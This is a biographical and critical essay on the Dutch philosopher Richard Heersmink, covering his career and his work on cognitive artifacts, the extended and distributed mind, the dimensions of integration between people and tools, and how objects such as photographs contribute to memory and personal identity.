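# Richard Heersmink: his career and his work on extended cognition

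## Career, teachers and collaborators

Richard Heersmink is an assistant professor of philosophy at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He studies the role that objects and technologies, from notebooks to search engines and chatbots, play in how people think, remember and form an identity. On his staff page, he describes the question behind this work as "Who are we in relation to technology?" and also asks what relationship people should want to have with it. He trained in biochemistry before turning to philosophy and took his doctorate at Macquarie University in Sydney. He taught at three Australian universities before moving to Tilburg in 2022.

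Heersmink mostly studies cognitive artifacts, which are human-made objects, such as maps, diaries and calculators, that help people perform mental tasks. Philosophers disagree about whether such objects can be part of thought, though hardly anyone denies that they are useful to it. The dispute was twelve years old when Heersmink began his doctorate in 2010.

### Otto's notebook and the two principles

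The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers started the debate over extended cognition with *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which they argued that things outside the body can, under some conditions, be part of a person's thinking and not merely aids to it. One of their cases comes from the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it with a button takes about 300, including the time needed to select the button, and players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit at all. If a neural implant did the rotating, most people would call that cognition. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently, since objecting that it is outside the skull would assume what is in dispute. They generalise this into the parity principle, which is that a process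 carried out by part of the world is cognitive if we would call it cognitive were it done in the head.

Clark and Chalmers's better-known case is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she searched her memory. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. Otto may lose the notebook, but Inga's memory also fails her when she is asleep or drunk.

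An opponent can answer that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does. Their reply appeals to simplicity, and a reader who thinks the extra step really happens has no reason to accept it.

John Sutton, who became Heersmink's doctoral supervisor, accepted the conclusion but thought the parity principle was a poor argument for it. In *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity* (2010), he compared the entries in Otto's notebook with Inga's memories. The entries are separate, stay as Otto wrote them and do nothing until he reads them. Inga's memories may blend and interfere with one another, and later experience reshapes them. These differences count against external records if such records must work as memories do to be part of a cognitive system. Under Sutton's alternative, the complementarity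 principle, outside resources can be part of a cognitive system because they differ from the brain, doing what it does badly or not at all. He described the two principles as successive "waves" of one theory and considered them compatible.

Heersmink sided with complementarity. In *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (2014), he illustrates it with sketching. A mental image is fairly fixed and it is hard to see new forms in it, so a designer draws it on paper, where new forms are easier to see and far more detail fits. His other example is writing with a word processor, which lets a person cut, move and restructure an argument much too long to rearrange in the head. He sees little point in building an external copy of something the brain already does well.

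Heersmink thinks it would be a mistake to turn the complementarity principle into an if-then test like the parity principle. A great many things outside the head complement what goes on inside it, and a rule that made them all parts of the mind would invite the objection known as cognitive bloat. Complementarity therefore explains why people use tools, but it doesn't settle when a tool has become part of someone's thinking. In his doctoral thesis, Heersmink responded by treating the closeness of person and tool as a matter of degree.

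Heersmink also draws on distributed cognition, the study of mental work as spread over people and tools, as in a ship's navigation team. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins is its leading figure. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (2013), he contrasts it with the extended mind. He says Clark and Chalmers pick out cases in which thinking crosses the boundary of an organism that remains at the centre. Distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition, at any scale from a brain to a society, without assuming a centre. Hutchins gives the example of a queue at a counter, where people's positions show who arrived first, so nobody has to remember. He grants that no experiment could refute the perspective, because it makes no empirical claim, and he regards the extended mind as a hypothesis that one can propose within it. Heersmink has associated himself with both approaches.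 He describes his view of people and artifacts as a "distributed cognition view" on his CVs and as "extended and distributed" on his Tilburg page.

### Saxion, Twente and Delft

Heersmink took his first degree, a double major in biochemistry and biotechnology, at Saxion, a university of applied sciences in Enschede, from 2001 to 2005. According to his CV from about 2021, his undergraduate thesis was on using antibodies to detect and block the molecules that make neural cells stick together. He then did a master's in the philosophy of science, technology and society at the University of Twente, also in Enschede (2005–2009). His master's thesis, *Ghost in the Machine*, was about brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a machine through brain signals, and how they relate to their users. Johnny Søraker, Philip Brey and Anton Nijholt supervised it. He was thus already studying how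 people relate to devices before he went to Australia. During the master's he also spent three months of 2008 at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, taking courses in neuroethics and the philosophy of risk under Sven Ove Hansson.

After a short spell as an assistant at Twente, Heersmink became a junior researcher in computer and information ethics at Delft (2009–2010), where he worked on ETICA, a European project on the ethics of emerging information technology. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the consortium used government papers and the publications of research institutes to identify eleven technologies likely to matter within 10 to 15 years, among them artificial intelligence, robotics and neuroelectronics. It then asked what ethical problems each would raise and recommended, among other things,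 that policymakers set up ethical impact assessments modelled on environmental ones. The consortium accepted that any of its predictions might prove wrong. Heersmink co-wrote two 2010 papers with seven others, led by Bernd Stahl, on how to identify such ethical problems in advance.

His other work from Delft was a map of the literature on computer ethics, published in 2011 with Jeroen van den Hoven, Nees Jan van Eck and Jan van den Berg. They collected the titles and abstracts of 1,027 articles published between 2003 and 2009 in twelve journals and three volumes of conference proceedings. An algorithm found 1,368 noun phrases that occurred at least six times. The team removed 661 uninformative ones by hand, and a second algorithm chose the 400 most specific of the rest. VOSviewer, a program that van Eck had co-developed, then mapped these 400 terms, placing them closer together the more often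 they appeared in the same article. The terms formed three clusters, around privacy, ethics and the Internet.

The division into three was partly the team's choice, since they tried finer divisions and found them less satisfactory. The data covered only work in English. Discussions of identity, a subject Heersmink later wrote a lot about, seemed to be less prominent in those years. The map is his most cited publication, with 214 citations on Google Scholar according to his 2024 CV, against 149 for the most cited of his papers on cognitive artifacts.

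### The Macquarie years

Heersmink began his doctorate in Macquarie's Department of Cognitive Science in 2010, with Sutton as principal supervisor and Richard Menary as second supervisor. In his thesis, *The Varieties of Situated Cognitive Systems*, dated July 2014, Heersmink (2014) classifies cognitive artifacts and describes how closely people and artifacts combine. Paul Griffiths, Beth Preston and Wybo Houkes examined the thesis.

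Sutton came to the extended mind from the history of ideas about memory. His short University of Edinburgh profile, *Prof John Sutton*, lists degrees in classics from Oxford and in philosophy from Sydney, and a book on memory traces from Descartes to connectionism. He wanted the theory to be useful outside philosophy. One case study in his 2010 chapter is Evelyn Tribble's work on Shakespearean acting companies as extended cognitive systems. Another concerns the medieval and Renaissance arts of memory, whose practitioners memorized elaborate architectures to aid recall, internalizing an external structure. He also worked with psychologists, and *The psychology of memory, extended cognition, and socially distributed remembering* (Sutton, Harris and colleagues, 2010) brought research on how people remember together into the philosophical debate. Heersmink adopted Sutton's complementarity principle,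 his interest in memory, and his proposal that links between people and resources vary along several dimensions.

Menary's theme was integration, meaning how inner and outer processes come to function as one system. In the 2014 paper, Heersmink credits him with two of the dimensions then under discussion, manipulation and transformation. Manipulation concerns what a person does with an external resource, and transformation concerns how using it changes the person's own abilities. Menary also edited the MIT Press volume *The Extended Mind*, which included Sutton's chapter on complementarity. Menary and Sutton were still developing the second version of the theory when they supervised Heersmink, and his thesis reads most naturally as a contribution from inside that programme.

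Neil Levy, a philosopher who works on neuroethics, was Heersmink's research mentor at Macquarie. They also supervised Dinyar Mistry's doctoral thesis on the ethics of the singularity (the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence), with Levy as main supervisor.

In March 2012, midway through his doctorate, Heersmink helped to organise a workshop at Macquarie called "Distributed Cognition and Distributed Agency", and spoke there on the varieties of relations between cognition and artifacts. The same year he presented a "matrix" of such relations at a symposium in Birmingham. The resulting proceedings paper was the first published version of the framework in his thesis. Two more workshops followed at Macquarie that December, one on skill and expertise.

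He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher (2014–2015) and then as a lecturer in philosophy (2015–2018). His CV lists only one award under "Grants", a $15,000 New Staff grant from the university that paid for relief from teaching. It also lists his work evaluating other people's applications to much larger schemes, including the Dutch VICI and the Polish OPUS.

### Melbourne and Tilburg

He moved from Sydney to Melbourne, where he was a lecturer at La Trobe University (2018–2021) and then Monash University (2021–2022). In both posts he taught a broad range of subjects, from ethics and political theory to critical thinking. He drew on his research in some of the courses, including a critical thinking course at La Trobe that covered search engines, Wikipedia and fake news, and an honours seminar at Monash on theories of the self.

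Heersmink has been at Tilburg University since 2022. As of mid-2026, he coordinates a one-year master's track there in the philosophy of data and digital society. The university's research portal lists talks by him in March and July 2026 on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on cognitive deskilling, the loss of a mental skill when a tool takes over the work that exercised it. He also gave a talk in June on the self, and his chapter on memory and technology is due to appear in an Oxford handbook.

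### Co-authors

Heersmink wrote 22 of the 36 publications on his 2024 CV without co-authors, including nearly all his papers on identity. His collaborative work is mostly about the Internet, education and, more recently, emotion and AI.

Heersmink and Sutton wrote a 2020 article on whether the Web extends the mind or merely supports it. His most frequent collaborators on that subject are Paul Smart and Robert Clowes. In 2017 the three published a book-length survey, *Minds Online*, and a chapter on the "cognitive ecology" of the Internet. Their 2024 chapter on the ethics of the extended mind covers mental privacy and manipulation. In 2020 Heersmink and J. Adam Carter published a paper on the philosophy of memory technologies in *Memory Studies*, a journal that Sutton co-edited and for which Heersmink later handled book reviews.

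Simon Knight had written a master's dissertation on the extended mind and education. After moving to Sydney, he came across an article by Heersmink about the Internet, noticed that Heersmink was "down the road at Macquarie", and sent him a note. About a year later, this led to a 2018 article on how schools should teach and examine people whose thinking depends partly on tools. Its main case is Danish students who may use the Internet in exams. Alexander Gillett was a doctoral student at Macquarie under Menary, with Heersmink as associate supervisor. In 2019, Gillett and Heersmink wrote about how navigation systems affect their users' intellectual virtues.

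Heersmink works with Giulia Piredda and Marco Fasoli on affectivity, the role of feeling in people's relation to objects. In 2024 the three wrote the introduction to a set of papers on affectivity and technology in the journal *Topoi*. Heersmink had organised a symposium on the same theme in Parma in 2022. He wrote his 2024 paper on large language models, which deals with transparency and trust, with his Tilburg colleagues Barend de Rooij, Jimena Clavel Vázquez and Matteo Colombo.

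### The 2020 ranking

In 2020 the newspaper *The Australian* named Heersmink "field leader" in philosophy in Australia, a distinction listed on his CVs. The newspaper's annual research magazine gave this title to the Australian-based researcher with the most citations in a field's top 20 journals over the previous five years, according to the University of Newcastle's *Our researchers recognised in The Australian’s Research 2020 magazine* (2020). Swinburne University of Technology's *Swinburne researchers among Australia’s top achievers* (2020) adds that the magazine covered 255 fields, used analysis by a firm called League of Scholars, and had a separate list for career performance. The citation data came mainly from Google Scholar, according to CRADLE, a research centre at Deakin University.

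The result is good evidence that other researchers were using his recent articles. It doesn't measure their quality, and it leaves out books, older work and articles in journals beyond the twenty. Cognitive science was a separate field in the ranking, led by Scott Brown of Newcastle, so Heersmink competed only against other philosophers, many of whom work on subjects rarely cited outside philosophy. He also may not have needed many citations to come first. His CV from about 2021 lists 58 citations for his 2017 paper in *Synthese* and 54 for his 2018 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, and those are probably two of the articles that put him first.

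## The Macquarie doctorate on how people and tools combine

In 2009 Robert Wilson and Andy Clark wrote that the most important task in the study of thinking with tools was to trace how inner and outer resources complement each other. Heersmink pointed out that they had not explained how the two combine, or how closely. The complementarity principle applies equally to someone who glances at a clock and someone who fills ten pages working out a proof. In the first part of his thesis, Heersmink classifies the things people think with, especially artifacts. In the second, he sets out dimensions along which a person and an artifact can be more or less integrated, and applies them to molecular biology laboratories. He published the main parts of the thesis as articles.

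### What makes something a cognitive artifact

Clark had called a taxonomy of external props the field's "Holy Grail". *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Artifacts* (Heersmink, 2013) supplied one for human-made objects. Several earlier definitions required a cognitive artifact to represent something, but Heersmink treats cognitive artifacts as a functional kind, a class defined purely by what its members are for. A map and an abacus both qualify, although they look nothing alike. A hammer normally doesn't, even though people have to see it and think about it to use it, because driving in a nail doesn't complete a mental task.

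Hutchins had deliberately avoided defining such a class because he feared that it would draw attention away from everything else people think with. He gave the example of Micronesian navigators, who steer by the stars using learned ways of seeing. Heersmink answers by naming the other components separately. He calls the ways of seeing techniques and the stars "naturefacts", natural objects that people use for a purpose. He concentrates on artifacts because people can shape their content, which they can't do with a star. He had changed his mind since *Mind and Artifact*, which a year earlier had proposed counting natural objects as cognitive artifacts too.

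He then separates artifacts that represent something from those that don't. Following the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he divides the first group into icons, indices and symbols. An icon shares a structure with its object, as a map does with a city. An index has a direct causal connection to its object, as a weathervane does to the wind. Symbols, such as words and numerals, get their meaning from rules and shared use. Many objects combine these types, such as a thermometer, which is an index with numerals printed on it, so he classifies each object by the type that predominates.

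Heersmink calls artifacts that don't represent anything "ecological". Some are useful because of where people put them. A person who always leaves the car keys in the same spot doesn't have to remember where they are, and a rented DVD on the desk is a reminder to return it. Others are useful because people can rearrange them, as Scrabble players do with their tiles to find words.

The DVD is a harder case than the tiles because one could say it stands for the errand. In 2012 Heersmink said something similar about an empty milk bottle left out as a reminder to buy milk. He later denied that such objects represent anything, because they don't resemble their targets and aren't connected to them by a causal link or a shared convention. So the classification depends on whether one person can make an object a representation by giving it a meaning.

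Nobody manufactures DVDs as reminders, either, so Heersmink (2016), in *The metaphysics of cognitive artefacts*, borrows a distinction from Beth Preston, one of his thesis examiners. An artifact's proper function is the use that explains why people keep making it. People have made abacus-like devices since at least about 300 BC because they help with sums, so that is their proper function, though a child may also play with one. A system function is typically an improvised use, as when someone writes an idea on a napkin, or a bartender lines up differently shaped glasses to keep track of the order of drinks. Preston's improvised uses were all ongoing, but Heersmink adds one-offs like the napkin and places all of them on a continuum. An improvised function can also become a proper one, as with the model of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick improvised from cardboard cut-outs and metal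 clamps. Models like it are now standard in biology textbooks.

### The eight dimensions

Clark and Chalmers had said that an outside resource must meet conditions such as trust and reliable access to be part of someone's mind. In his paper on the dimensions of integration, published online in 2014 and in print in 2015, Heersmink turns these conditions into matters of degree and adds others, drawing on Sutton, Menary, Wilson and Clark, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Each dimension describes a relation between a person and an artifact, so the same artifact can rank higher on a dimension for one user than for another.

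The first is information flow. It is one-way when a person reads a clock or a timetable, whose content someone else has supplied. It is two-way when people write an appointment in a diary and look it up later. In reciprocal flow, each thing written down depends on what came before. Someone writing an academic paper, for example, starts with a rough outline, which prompts details, which prompt changes to the outline. Heersmink considers this much closer integration than using a diary. He also includes bandwidth, the amount of information a person takes in or writes down in a given time.

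Reliability is about access. A paper diary is available as long as its owner remembers to bring it. A phone also needs charging, but an online calendar is still accessible if the phone is lost. Portability matters too, since a fifty-kilogram compass would be useless to a hiker even if it were accurate. Durability is how long and how often a person uses the artifact, from a shopping list used once to a ruler a carpenter uses for years.

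Trust concerns whether the user takes the information to be true. People may trust it explicitly, after checking it, or implicitly, as they usually do with their own notes and with timetables that many others rely on. With networked tools, trust depends on privacy and security. Heersmink describes an Australian television advertisement in which a child at home adds items to the shopping list on a parent's phone.

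He distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Procedural transparency is the ease with which someone uses a tool without attending to it, and informational transparency is the ease with which the user understands the information it gives. A tool can have one without the other, as when a person leafs effortlessly through a book in a foreign language but understands none of it.

Individualization is how much the user has tailored the artifact, as Sterelny has done by underlining and writing comments in some of his books. In the most individualized cases, which Sterelny calls entrenchment, the person's habits have also adapted to the artifact.

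The last dimension, transformation, covers changes in the user's brain and skills and in the artifact itself. Children learn to multiply on the page before they can do it in their heads, and visitors who use a map of a city for long enough no longer need it. The map is an awkward example for a scale of integration, because the visitors who have absorbed it most fully stop using it.

In *Mind and Artifact*, Heersmink placed Otto's notebook on an earlier version of these dimensions. He has not done the same for a road sign, but he says that its information flows one way, that it is not individualized, and that it presumably has some transforming effect. The sign's other placements below follow from his definitions.

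| Dimension | Otto's notebook | A road sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Two-way: he writes entries and reads them later | One-way |
| Reliability | High: he always carries it | High where it stands, none elsewhere |
| Durability | Permanent | One-off for a visitor, repeated for a commuter |
| Trust | High and implicit: he wrote it himself | High and implicit: everyone relies on it |
| Procedural transparency | High | High |
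| Informational transparency | High | High for those who know the conventions |
| Individualization | Very high: entrenched | None |
| Transformation | Low, though written language has changed him | Probably slight |

The sign does about as well as the notebook on trust and on both kinds of transparency. The difference is that Otto writes the notebook's entries, carries it everywhere and has built his routines around it. Heersmink puts the notebook in a "higher region" of the scale and a tourist's map in the middle. The cases he regards as obviously extended are higher still. They have reciprocal flow and have transformed the user's brain, and Otto's notebook, though the most famous example of an extended mind, has neither feature.

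### Multiplying on paper, an abacus and a calculator

The 2012 version had a further dimension, the distribution of computation between person and tool, which Heersmink later moved into a separate discussion of functions. One of his examples is multiplying 3,567 by 5,674, which most people can't do unaided. On paper, the person does the computing. The first step is 7 times 4, which most people remember or work out in their heads. They write down the 8 and carry the 2, and the page keeps the partial results that would otherwise overload their memory. On an abacus, moving the beads is the computing, so the person and the device do it jointly. With a calculator, the person keys in the numbers and the device produces 20,239,158. In Heersmink's terms, the three tools have the same macro-function, helping someone calculate, but different micro-functions.

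Heersmink's dimensions measure how closely a person and a tool work together, and this integration can be low even when the tool does most of the work. A difficult calculation on paper is one of his standard examples of reciprocal flow, because each step builds on the last. A calculator that takes one question and returns one answer has only two-way flow by the same definition. On this dimension, the paper is more closely integrated with its user than the calculator is, even though it computes nothing.

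### Instruments in the biology laboratory

*The cognitive integration of scientific instruments* (Heersmink 2015, printed in 2016) is the fullest application of the framework and covers four things that biologists use.

The first is a computer simulation of a protein folding into its final shape. The real process takes milliseconds, but researchers can slow the simulation down a hundred to a thousand times, rotate it and zoom in. Information flow is reciprocal. Trust is explicit, since modellers check the result against the protein's actual structure when that is known. Heersmink rates the integration as dense. He rates the laboratory notebook the same way, since researchers use it to plan experiments, record results and work through equations.

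Heersmink rates a pH-meter, which measures acidity, high on access, durability, trust and both kinds of transparency. But he rates its integration as shallow, because information flows only from the meter to the researcher and nobody tailors the device.

His fourth case is an organised workbench. To isolate DNA, a researcher adds chemicals in a fixed order, beginning with an enzyme that breaks open the cells and a detergent that removes the membranes. If the bottles are placed in that order, the researcher doesn't have to remember the steps. The bench scores high on most dimensions, but its flow is two-way and the arrangement changes with the experiment. Heersmink rates it medium and calls such benches candidates for embedded cognition, meaning they support thinking without being part of it.

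These scores are Heersmink's informed judgements. He had a degree in biochemistry, but he reports no observations of working laboratories. He found no examples in the literature where biologists use artifacts the way Scrabble players use tiles, and he says only observation could show whether they do.

The ratings also show that integration depends heavily on information flow. Heersmink concludes that no measuring instrument of this kind can be deeply integrated, because its user can change the reading only by changing the thing measured. The bench raises a different problem because its profile is almost the same as that of Otto's notebook, with two-way flow, high scores for access, trust, transparency and individualization, and little transformation. The only clear difference is durability, and it is hard to see how that alone could make the notebook part of a mind and the bench a mere support.

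### A scale without a threshold

Robert Clowes, later one of Heersmink's co-authors, commented on the 2012 version that some dimensions probably matter more than others, and suggested trust and transparency, at least for external memory. Heersmink replied that singling out some dimensions would encourage people to overlook the rest, such as how tools change their users. That is a good reason to examine all eight, but it doesn't show that they matter equally, and his treatment of the pH-meter suggests that they don't. Clowes was right that the dimensions need weighting, although information flow, which he had not singled out, mattered most in the laboratory study.

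Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa had raised the objection of cognitive bloat, that too much would count as mind. On Heersmink's scale, the many useful things that score low remain supports for the mind rather than parts of it. He also uses the objection against the philosopher of science Ronald Giere, a fellow supporter of distributed cognition. Giere had counted anything that affects a cognitive system's output in scientifically relevant ways as part of that system, and so treated the whole Indiana University Cyclotron Facility as one cognitive system. Heersmink finds this too liberal and proposes judging membership by degree of integration instead.

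Heersmink doesn't say how much integration is enough for cognition to count as extended. In 2012 he wrote that the dimensions give no clear way to separate embedded from extended cognition. In the later papers he describes clear cases at either end and a grey area between them. A distinction can have clear cases without an exact boundary, as with baldness, so the grey area is not a serious problem in itself.

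The more serious problem concerns the highest scores. An opponent can accept all of Heersmink's scores and still hold that Otto has a mind inside his skull and a notebook that he uses very closely. The dimensions measure how closely Otto and the notebook work together, but they can't settle whether working together closely enough makes the notebook part of his mind, which is the point in dispute. The framework gives people who already accept that minds can extend beyond the body a sensible way to limit that claim, but it gives others little reason to accept it. Heersmink calls the framework a toolbox for studying integration, which is a fair description.

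### The exchange with Kiran and Verbeek

The philosophers of technology Asle Kiran and Peter-Paul Verbeek raised a different objection, that describing technology as an extension of human beings still treats the two as separate things. Heersmink replied to five of their arguments early in his doctorate, in *Defending Extension Theory* (2011). The exchange is usually dated to 2012, when the reply appeared in print.

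In three related arguments, Kiran and Verbeek claimed that extension theory places technology outside the person, therefore misses how technology shapes human existence, and reduces tools to neutral instruments. Heersmink answers that they lump together very different theories. In weaker versions, tools amplify abilities but remain distinct from their users, while in stronger ones, such as Clark's, person and tool can form a single system, so the charge of separation fails against them. Even those who held weaker versions cared about how tools change people. Marshall McLuhan thought that an extension numbs the faculty it extends, and that the wheel had left people's powers of movement less developed.

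Kiran and Verbeek also argued that a tool hides some things as it reveals others. A telescope magnifies a small patch of sky and cuts out the rest. Heersmink conceded that extension theorists had neglected this. His own framework has the same gap, since none of its eight dimensions covers what a tool hides from its user.

The remaining argument was about trust, which Kiran and Verbeek thought extension theorists reduced to reliance on a device. They thought people should also consider how they entrust themselves to technology and take responsibility for how it shapes them. Heersmink welcomes this idea as an addition but denies that it refutes the view of trust as reliance. In his later framework, trust is even narrower and concerns only whether the user believes the information.

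### The Web

In *Cognition and the Web* (2018, printed in 2020), Heersmink and Sutton discussed whether using the Web can extend the mind, a question on which supporters of the extended mind disagreed. Clark had denied in 2008 that looking things up on Google with a phone qualifies. David Ludwig argued that Wikipedia meets all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions except the requirement that the user has endorsed the information in the past, and that this requirement should be dropped. People with easy access to Wikipedia would then already know a vast number of things they have never read.

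Heersmink and Sutton also consider a proposal from psychology that the Web is a partner in transactive memory, which is the shared memory of a couple or group whose members keep track of who knows what. They doubt this because people who remember together prompt one another. In one recorded conversation, a long-married couple try to recall a show from their honeymoon more than 40 years earlier. The wife remembers that John Hanson was in it, and the husband then recalls the title, *Desert Song*. Google's suggested searches are also cues, but Heersmink and Sutton find no comparable back-and-forth in them.

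They then score three websites for an imagined typical college student. Wikipedia is easy to reach and use, but the student normally only reads it and doesn't tailor it, so its overall integration is low to medium. The film database IMDB scores medium, partly because users can keep lists of films they want to see. Google Search scores medium to high because the student enters queries, uses it daily and gets personalised results. Its informational transparency is low to medium because most students don't know how Google ranks pages. This stretches the original definition, which was about understanding the information itself, not how a system had selected it.

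They conclude that most Web applications of the time were not deeply integrated and are better seen as a scaffold, a support for memory and thought. They accept that some highly personalised applications on phones and other portable devices, such as calendars and notes, may already be capable of deep integration. Much of their argument relies on a one-way flow of information, which reasonably described most websites in 2018 but doesn't fit the chatbots Heersmink wrote about later.

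The article also bears on his dispute with Clowes. Heersmink and Sutton single out information flow, trust, informational transparency and accessibility as especially important for the Web, which gives Clowes part of what he had asked for. They present their general approach as neutral on whether minds extend into the world, and think it more useful to ask what the Web does for and to people's thinking. Their verdict answers the second question more convincingly. It shows that students used Wikipedia much less closely than Otto uses his notebook, which even a critic who thinks the notebook was never part of Otto's mind could accept.

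## Objects, memory and personal identity

In 2016 Heersmink turned to diaries, photographs and other objects that people use to remember their own lives. He mainly argues that such objects can be part of who a person is. These objects differ from Otto's notebook, which holds facts such as addresses, and from most of the artifacts in his thesis, which help people with practical tasks. He began this work at Macquarie and continued it at La Trobe and Monash.

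### The argument for a distributed self

Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed selves*, which appeared in print in 2017, combines the extended mind with the narrative view of the self. The argument has three steps:

1. Who a person is over time consists in an unfolding life story built from autobiographical memory.
2. Information outside the body can, under some conditions, be part of a person's autobiographical memory.
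3. So information outside the body can be part of the self.

The first step comes from the philosopher Marya Schechtman. John Locke had tied a person's identity over time to memories of particular past experiences. But people forget most of what happens to them and usually keep only the gist of the rest. Someone may remember seeing the film *Interstellar* last year but struggle to recall the plot. Schechtman therefore compares the self to a biography rather than the archive that Locke's theory suggests. In her view, people pick out the events that matter to them, connect them into a story and keep revising it, and this story makes them who they are.

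Heersmink says he is assuming the first step, and he doesn't defend it against philosophers who reject it. Eric Olson, for example, holds that people are animals and that memory matters little to their identity. The argument depends most on the second step, because someone can accept Schechtman's view and still think that every memory in the story is in the brain. Critics have also attacked the third step, although it looks like a simple inference.

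### Mugs, boxes and lifelogs

In *The narrative self, distributed memory, and evocative objects*, Heersmink (2017) discusses "evocative objects", the sociologist Sherry Turkle's term for things that bring back their owner's past. Photographs do this by resembling what happened. A souvenir or an old suitcase doesn't resemble the trip, so its owner has more room to reinterpret the trip.

Heersmink's main evidence about ordinary belongings comes from Daniela Petrelli, Steve Whittaker and Jens Brockmeier, who in 2008 asked people to show an interviewer around their homes and explain which objects mattered to them. One participant had owned a mug for nearly 20 years. She bought it while working in publishing in London and associated it with a fulfilling time in her career and with buying her first house. Heersmink uses the mug to answer Lynne Rudder Baker, who objected that if people keep merging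 with different objects, no lasting person remains. He replies that some objects stay the same for decades while their owners' memories change.

These studies show that people value such objects and talk about the past through them. That is weaker than the second step, since one would expect the same if the mug merely reminded its owner of London. Some of the findings also fit Heersmink's account poorly. Most of the objects related to roughly the last ten years, so the mug was unusually old. People often kept their most meaningful objects in boxes and rarely handled them, and an object that nobody handles scores low on most of his eight dimensions of integration. He added a ninth, autobiographical dependency, which is how much a person needs the object in order to remember, and an object stored in a box can score high on it.

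He also discusses lifelogs, which are digital records of a person's daily life. The computer scientist Gordon Bell tried to record nearly everything, including receipts, letters and business cards. Bell enjoyed mementos more in digital form, so he planned to photograph his grandmother's blanket and give the original to his son. Heersmink thinks a complete record is the wrong aim, since a life story is selective.

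He prefers the work of Masashi Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, who made video biographies of 15 to 60 minutes for twelve people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. The participants and their families saw the videos as a way to preserve the person's "personhood". Heersmink quotes this remark in several papers, but it is evidence of how the families felt, not evidence that the videos were part of anyone. In another study by the same team, five patients compared all the pictures from a wearable camera with 24 that their partner had chosen and narrated. Three preferred the full set. One was annoyed that her partner had picked things that meant something to him and not to her, so an object can support a person's life story and still misrepresent it in that person's view.

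### Do objects only trigger memories?

The obvious objection to the second step is that the memory is in the brain and the object only triggers it. In 2016 Heersmink conceded that research on wearable cameras seemed to suggest this. One such camera, the SenseCam, hangs around the neck and takes a picture whenever its sensors detect a change, such as a change in light. Catherine Loveday and Martin Conway found that its pictures brought back memories an amnesic patient couldn't otherwise reach, and worked better than written records. This supports the objection, since a picture can only bring back a memory that is still there.

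Heersmink answered that if someone can't retrieve a memory without a cue, the cue is plausibly part of the memory system. But needing something doesn't make it part of the system. If it did, a lamp that someone needs to see a photograph would also be part of the system.

He gives a better answer in *Extended mind and artifactual autobiographical memory* (2022), where he distinguishes degrees of dependency. The day after a graduation ceremony, people remember it vividly without help. Some years later they may recall their pride and who came, but need the photographs to remember where they had dinner. Many years later they may know only that the ceremony took place. Memories lose detail, and the brain reconstructs them each time a person recalls them. When dependency is strong, Heersmink argues, the photograph supplies information that the brain has lost, and the person combines it with what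 they still remember.

Heersmink's example of a photo album shows how this might work. Unaided, he knows when he went on holiday to Lombok, in Indonesia, and remembers a few scenes. With an album of more than a hundred photographs, he recalls many more events, in more detail and in a more accurate order. The holiday is part of his life story, as the first step requires. The second step depends on what the album does. If he sees a picture of a beach and then remembers walking along it, the picture has triggered a memory. But he might also see a picture of a restaurant he has completely forgotten and learn from it that he ate there, much as a stranger could.

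Heersmink needs a case in between, in which he dimly remembers the meal and the photograph fills in the faces and the room. Since ordinary remembering also pieces fragments together, it is reasonable to call the result a memory and to say that some of its content came from the album. The album therefore did more than trigger a complete memory. But the case doesn't show whether the album was part of his remembering or a source he consulted while remembering, which is also the dispute about Otto's notebook.

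Heersmink's most extreme case is Patrick Jones, whose severe amnesia prevents him from forming lasting new memories. Jones keeps notes on his phone and computer about what he has done and whom he has talked to. The notes can't trigger memories his brain never stored, so Heersmink concludes that the notes themselves are his memories. They give Jones facts about his past, but he can't relive any of it.

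A reviewer objected that Jones doesn't recognise the retrieved memories as his own. Heersmink replied that what matters is how a record came about. On the causal theory of memory, a real memory must come from a trace that an experience left in the brain. Heersmink proposes a looser version in which the trace can be outside the brain. Jones's record fits this version because he had the experience, held it briefly in short-term memory and wrote it down.

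This test works for Jones's notes but is a problem for the SenseCam, which takes pictures automatically, including pictures of things the wearer never noticed. The causal chain can therefore run from the event to the camera without passing through anyone's experience. By Heersmink's test, many pictures in a lifelog may not be memories, although he treats lifelogs as one of his best examples.

Counting dependency towards integration also has an odd consequence. Linda Henkel found in 2014 that people remembered museum objects in less detail if they had photographed them. If taking a photograph weakens a person's memory, the person depends more on the photograph, which then counts as more a part of them. Heersmink accepts that lifelogs may have this effect and thinks people should decide how much of it they want.

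### Which self is distributed

Robert Wilson, who accepts that mental processes can extend into the world, disputes the third step. He argues that a belief can depend on things outside the body and still belong to an individual whose boundary is the skin. An album could then be part of how someone remembers without being part of that person.

In *Varieties of the extended self* (2020), a survey from his time at La Trobe, Heersmink answers by separating several things that philosophers call the self. The minimal self is the immediate subject of experience. A person, in Locke's sense, can also reason and reflect. The narrative self is the life story. Wilson and Baker are talking about the subject of experience, and Heersmink agrees with them that it doesn't extend. He claims only that the narrative self does. Tom Buller thinks persons can't extend because conscious experience can't. Heersmink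 had replied to him earlier that the self also includes memories and beliefs that a person isn't currently thinking about.

The reply makes the thesis easier to defend and less surprising. If the self in question is a story, part of it can be in an album, roughly as part of a biography can be in an appendix. Wilson could accept that and still deny that part of a person is located in an object. Heersmink had also granted in 2017 that someone cut off from all objects and other people would keep a core self with a thinner story, and that people, not objects, construct the story.

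In the survey he made a bolder claim, that people can't develop a narrative self without extending their memories. His evidence is research on how mothers help their children learn to tell their life stories. It shows that children causally depend on help, but not that the mother is part of the child's memory. Heersmink himself distinguishes supports for memory from parts of it, so he shouldn't have treated the two as the same.

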